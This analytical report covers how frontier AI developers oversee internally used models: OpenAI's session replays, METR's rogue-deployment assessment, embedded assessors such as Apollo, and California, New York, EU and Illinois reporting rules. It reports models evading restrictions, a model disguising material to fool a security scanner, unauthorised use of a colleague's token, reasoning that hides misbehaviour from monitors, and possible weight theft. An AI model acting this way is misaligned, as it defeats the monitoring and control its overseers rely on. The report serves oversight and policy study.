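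OpenAI's staff were more optimistic. An employee who posts as roon thought it a good sign for safety that the company had taken down a well-loved system even though this slowed its own progress. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued for careful measurement, monitoring and transparency, and rejected both alarmism and complacency. These views are compatible with much of the criticism, since thezvi also wants monitoring as one layer of defence. The two sides disagree about how much a developer can rely on monitoring when the model keeps trying to get around its restrictions.

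OpenAI tried to change the model as well as monitor it, and its later results suggest that the tendency can be reduced. GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol in the barrier tests described earlier, but it still tried to get around the obstacle far too often for a developer to stop relying on monitors. OpenAI reported that its safeguards caught more attempts by the long-running model, but it did not report whether the model made fewer. Publishing the number of attempts per thousand tasks before and after the changes, including blocked attempts, would help show how much of the improvement came from the model itself.

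## Outside assessments and legally required reports

Nearly all the public evidence about how models behave inside OpenAI comes from OpenAI. Outsiders can't check it by repeating the company's internal replay, because the employees' sessions, the code and the models' reasoning are confidential. They can test models that a developer gives them access to and read what it agrees to show them, and in a few recent cases they have spent some weeks working inside a developer. California requires the largest developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the public can't see those summaries.

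### Why an outsider can't repeat the replay

To replay employees' coding sessions, an outsider would need the sessions, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, the unreleased model and its raw chain of thought. The tool simulator also works better with read-only access to the company's internal services. All of this would be valuable to a competitor, and the broadcaster CNA reports that AI companies worry about evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals.

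A company could remove secrets from its sessions before handing them over, but that would also remove some of the model's opportunities to misbehave. If the company redacts every access token, for example, the replay can't show whether the model would have used one without permission. OpenAI's researchers tried replaying public chats from WildChat instead, but this gave much worse forecasts for the failures that matter most in agents.

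METR thinks outsiders experimenting on unreleased models would ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). This would include training code and the company's simulation tools. An outsider with that access could run the replay on the company's own machines and take away only the results.

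A company that refuses this could still let an outsider choose the sampling rule and write the grader, then run both itself and hand over the counts. It would be better still if the company couldn't read the grader's instructions, so that it couldn't train its models to satisfy them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a partial precedent, a pilot evaluation in which, according to three Google DeepMind employees, Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts. With a replay, the outsider would also need a way to confirm that the company had sampled from all the eligible sessions and not just the uneventful ones.

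Time also limits outside assessments. Three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident spent a total of six days on site, according to Mother Jones, and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They considered the agents' judgement and reliability significantly worse than a human researcher's.

### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's pilot covered the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026. METR wanted to know whether those agents could start a rogue deployment, and how well such a deployment would withstand different levels of security and monitoring.

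Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about what the models could do, how it used and monitored AI, and how quickly its AI was improving. METR tested the shared models and some public ones. It also drew on system cards and a red-teaming exercise (a deliberate attack meant to expose weaknesses) at Anthropic.

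METR assessed companies rather than individual models, and designed the exercise so that it could repeat the assessment periodically without waiting for a public release. This suits internal use, because a company can change the models it uses internally at any time. Anthropic, for example, began using Claude Mythos Preview internally eight days into the assessment period.

METR divided the risk into means (the harmful actions that agents could carry out), motive (whether they might attempt them), and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed against the company's safeguards). A replay provides evidence mainly about motive. It provides little about opportunity, because a tool simulator can show a break-in succeeding when the real system would have stopped it, or failing when it would have succeeded.

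METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but not a highly robust one. This is a judgement about what could happen, not an estimate of how often, so a company that fully accepted it still wouldn't know whether to expect an attempt every week or every century. The two kinds of evidence therefore complement each other, although METR's is the only one here that outsiders produced.

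METR has forecast that rogue deployments could soon become much more robust. The Hugging Face break-in in July makes that forecast harder to dismiss but doesn't confirm it.

#### What the companies could remove

METR wrote a private report for each company. The company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response, but the companies had no right to approve the report. This was an improvement on some earlier arrangements, which required METR to submit reports for approval.

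Companies could still redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR states that the companies removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR flagged a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant, which it admits was a subjective judgment. The report does not note the removal of some interesting supporting details.

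Until it approved the use of its information, any company could also have left the pilot without the public learning of it. METR says it offered this because its work depends on good relations with the companies. In some cases it also left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. The report's overall conclusion is therefore more reliable than any inference from what it leaves out. For example, a lack of criticism of one company doesn't show that METR found nothing to criticise.

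METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. In the meantime, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent a researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to study its internal systems, under an agreement that let the company redact their public summary.

### The assessors inside OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which will examine its models and safeguards during training and internal use. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says assessors will get some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. These include model checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff.

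Apollo's assessment is the most relevant to internal use. A team of six will work within OpenAI for four months and assess four claims, which thezvi quotes from the announcements:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

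Subversion here means covertly working against the developer's intentions, which is much narrower than the misbehaviour OpenAI counts in its replays. An agent that uses a colleague's token and tells the user about it has misbehaved without hiding anything. The long-running model that disguised material to get past a security scanner also told its user what it was doing. Apollo will have to decide whether deceiving a scanner while being open with the user counts as covert, and its verdict on the third claim may depend on the answer.

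The third claim also depends on the fourth, because a clean record of internal use is much weaker evidence if monitors can't detect the reasoning behind subversion. The order of work is therefore sensible, but the fourth claim may be hard to support for GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did.

METR's first task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run, and can sample from checkpoints and read training trajectories and monitoring records. This should produce good evidence about what a model learned to do in training, but the trajectories don't come from employees' sessions. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a broader test of the company's monitors,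 but haven't settled its scope.

Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after the main phase of training. In early 2027, the two organisations intend to do about eight more weeks of work, which would include examining how test results affect decisions to release a model. If that work also covers internal rollouts, it could help show whether a replay forecast has ever changed one, which OpenAI has not said in its publications.

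Goodfire studies models' internal workings and will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some findings. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair. The work may well make the models safer, but it is a weak outside check.

#### What they can publish

According to the announcement that thezvi quotes, Apollo plans two public reports. The first will cover what training rewarded, and the second will cover OpenAI's tests, its internal use of models and whether monitors could detect subversion. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

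Information from an employee is harder for Apollo to publish. Apollo must either establish it independently or get OpenAI to formally attest that it is true. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal affects Apollo's conclusions. These terms are better than a simple right of veto because readers at least learn that something is missing.

Transluce can't publicly share results about internal-only models. This is a serious restriction for internal deployment, because outsiders know least about those models.

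#### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access", but critics say the agreements fall well short of that. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors has access to the company's internal Slack and that only two seem able to talk to employees.

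Apollo can talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. Mother Jones adds that in many cases OpenAI approves the individual members of the assessors' teams.

The limits on an assessor's conversations with employees matter because employees know what the assessor has failed to ask about. For example, a developer could show an assessor an excellent replay of 54,000 coding tasks that leaves out sessions from the system where the riskiest agents work. An engineer on another team might be the only person to mention the omission.

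thezvi also quotes three former OpenAI safety researchers who consider the terms a retreat from the pledge and say they make it easy for the company to hide things. OpenAI had recently fired all three, ostensibly over how they shared information with outside collaborators, so they are parties to a dispute. But their complaint about access doesn't depend on their word, because the published terms show most of the restrictions.

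OpenAI replies that the field has no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. The company also says the work supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. That may be true, but Altman had promised more than the accord required. thezvi seems right that the assessments are worth having but don't fulfil the pledge. The blogger also notes that none of the four assessments is mainly meant to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

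### What the law requires

All of these assessments are voluntary. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI concern internal use whether or not a company has invited outside assessors. As of December 2026, only California's law clearly required regular reports on internal use.

#### California

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue.

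The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires such a developer to publish a framework, comply with it, and review it at least once a year. The framework must describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to release a model "or use it extensively internally".

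The company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must do this every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule and tells the office in writing. The office must restrict access to people who need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. A developer must publish a transparency report about a new model before or when it deploys the model, but an internal rollout doesn't require one, however many employees and automated processes use the model. For internal use, the developer publishes a general description of its approach and gives the state confidential summaries.

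The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. Most of what a replay finds is far less serious. A developer might reasonably decide that a forecast of how often an agent will delete the wrong files isn't an assessment of catastrophic risk and leave it out of the summary. Leaving out a forecast of how often the agent will disable monitoring would be harder to justify, since the law explicitly mentions models that get around oversight.

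Developers must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. One kind of critical incident occurs when a model deceives its developer to get past controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The long-running model's trick with the scanner resembles this kind of deception, but it would be difficult to prove that it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

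From 2027, the office must produce an annual report of anonymised, combined information about these incidents, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law. The report doesn't have to cover the internal-use summaries.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The exception would probably cover a developer whose summary included an honest forecast that turned out to be wrong by a factor of 21, but it might not cover one that knew its replay environment was broken and didn't disclose it. The Attorney General can seek civil penalties for violations.

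California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over how it secures and monitors the testing of its models. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the claims include public nuisance and unfair competition. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The case shows that developers can be sued over internal testing under laws that aren't specific to AI.

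#### New York, the European Union and Illinois

Delaney and colleagues describe the text of New York's RAISE Act as substantially identical to California's. It too requires both a framework that covers internal use and a report every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Neither law sets a minimum standard for the safeguards, so a company can comply by following a weak plan. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so its reporting duties did not yet apply in December 2026.

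The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks from developing and using those models, but it doesn't specify whether purely internal use counts. The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the act, defines "use" to include use by the signatory itself. Signatories must tell the European AI Office how they have used a model and how they expect to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. They must also justify accepting the remaining risks, describe their security measures and protect against insider threats, including models that steal their own weights.

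The act set these duties to begin for providers on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them to begin on 2 August 2026. A developer that hasn't signed the code must still comply with the act, but can do so in another way.

MINT Research reports that Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, will require large developers to commission independent compliance audits from 1 January 2028. An auditor could then check whether a company ran the replays it promised in its framework, which is roughly the check that thezvi finds missing from the agreements with OpenAI.

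| Rule | Who | What it requires on internal use | Recipient and timing | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | A framework and summaries of risk assessments | Framework to the public; summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Substantially the same as California | By default every three months | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
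| EU Code of Practice | Companies that have signed it | How they use the model, why the risk is acceptable, and security measures | European AI Office; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | Applies to signatories |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Independent compliance audits, which may cover commitments on internal use | Summaries to the public | Takes effect on 1 January 2028 |

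None of these rules requires a replay, or any other particular way of estimating how often a model misbehaves.

### A common format for the reports

Because the laws leave so much unspecified, Delaney and colleagues proposed a single format in April 2026 that would satisfy all three frameworks then in place. They ask for more than the law requires, and base many of the entries on risk reports Anthropic had already published.

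A report would cover two threats: a model that misbehaves on its own, and an employee or contractor who misuses, steals or tampers with a model. For each threat, the developer would provide evidence on means, motive and opportunity, a structure Delaney and colleagues took from METR.

| Threat | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous misbehaviour | Capability tests, real contribution to AI research, ability to reason covertly | Tests with bait, reward hacking, misbehaviour seen in use | Permissions, monitoring, attempts to defeat the safeguards |
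| Insider misuse | How much the model helps compared with public ones, resistance to harmful requests | Staff vetting, security violations | Who has access, logging, defences against coercion |

The developer would use this evidence to build a safety case, with separate arguments for the two threats. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments from means to weaken first as models become more capable. Arguments from opportunity depend on safeguards that a capable model may learn to defeat. They think safety will depend mostly on motive in the long run. If they are right, evidence about how models choose to behave will become more important, and replay is one of the few ways to gather it under conditions similar to normal work.

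The safety case only has to show that internal use adds little risk beyond that of publicly available AI. This standard works well for risks such as help with weapons, where one can compare the new model's answers with those of a public model. It works less well for sabotage of the developer's own research, because no public model has access to the training cluster and there is little to compare with.

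A system would need a new report if it posed a higher risk than the developer's public models and made the existing safety case out of date. This could happen if the system were more capable, had fewer safeguards, or came from a new training method that made misalignment harder to rule out. The developer would have 14 days to provide an update. A serious and unforeseen incident would also require a new safety case, and the developer would have to report every three months regardless.

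A 14-day deadline is short by regulatory standards but longer than a developer may take to decide on internal use. Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview before internal use lasted 24 hours, so a report on that schedule could arrive when staff had been using the model for nearly two weeks. For the safety case to affect the decision, the developer would have to write it before the rollout and use the 14 days only to send it.

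The scheme also treats adding a single tool as a minor change. This is usually sensible, since developers change their agents constantly. But a single tool could give an agent its first access to the training cluster, so it would be safer to base the exemption on what a tool lets the model reach.

Delaney and colleagues want each report to include the strongest arguments against its own conclusions and to explain any evidence it omits. The insider section would go to regulators in a confidential annex, because a list of the company's defences would help someone planning to get past them.

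### Where a replay would fit

A replay would mainly help fill one of the scheme's six boxes, the one for motive under autonomous misbehaviour. For that box, Delaney and colleagues already ask for misbehaviour that the developer has seen during internal use, with a deliberately low threshold for including it. A replay would add a forecast of misbehaviour by a model that staff haven't used yet.

OpenAI's published results for GPT-6 Astra show what such an entry might contain. The rate and its range below are calculated from the company's counts, assuming the tasks were independent.

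| Entry | What the replay provides | What the developer would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast rate | 34 severe flags in 54,218 tasks, or 63 per 100,000 | The range compatible with chance, about 43 to 88 |
| Sample | Number of tasks, their dates and the models that first did them | The share of all internal work that was eligible, and what it left out |
| Graders | The instructions, and whether the grader saw the chain of thought | How many known cases it catches, and how often it raises a false alarm |
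| Later check | A forecast fixed before the rollout | The realised rate, measured with the same grader |

The scheme already requires developers to report what share of known bad behaviour their AI monitors catch and how often the monitors raise false alarms. Applying the same requirement to replay graders would address one of the main weaknesses in the published forecasts. Developers must also report whether training has made a model's reasoning harder to monitor. This can happen by accident. Delaney and colleagues cite at least two incidents in which Anthropic unintentionally trained models against their chains of thought, affecting Mythos Preview and two other models. A regulator reading a low forecast rate would want to know about any such incident, because the grader may have relied on the model's reasoning.

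Replaying past conversations can't complete the parts of a report that cover insider threats. A replay shows how a model responds to requests that employees made in the past, and an employee who plans to steal the weights is unlikely to have left many examples. The developer has to write such requests itself to find out whether a model would help with the theft. It needs vetting and investigation to find out whether anyone on the staff intends to steal the weights.

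A replay also doesn't test security, because the simulated tools keep the candidate away from the company's real defences. The company needs penetration tests to check those defences, in which people or models attack them with the access they would have in actual use.

Severity is a partial exception, because a regulator would learn something about it from the ratings OpenAI's graders give each response. But to estimate the damage, the developer has to combine the forecast with the entries on access and monitoring.

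The three-month cycle would be particularly useful for later checking the forecast against the realised rate. A developer could include the forecast in the report that accompanies a rollout, then put the realised rate beside it in the next report. If regulators expected both numbers every time, a company would find it much harder to publish only the forecasts that turned out well.
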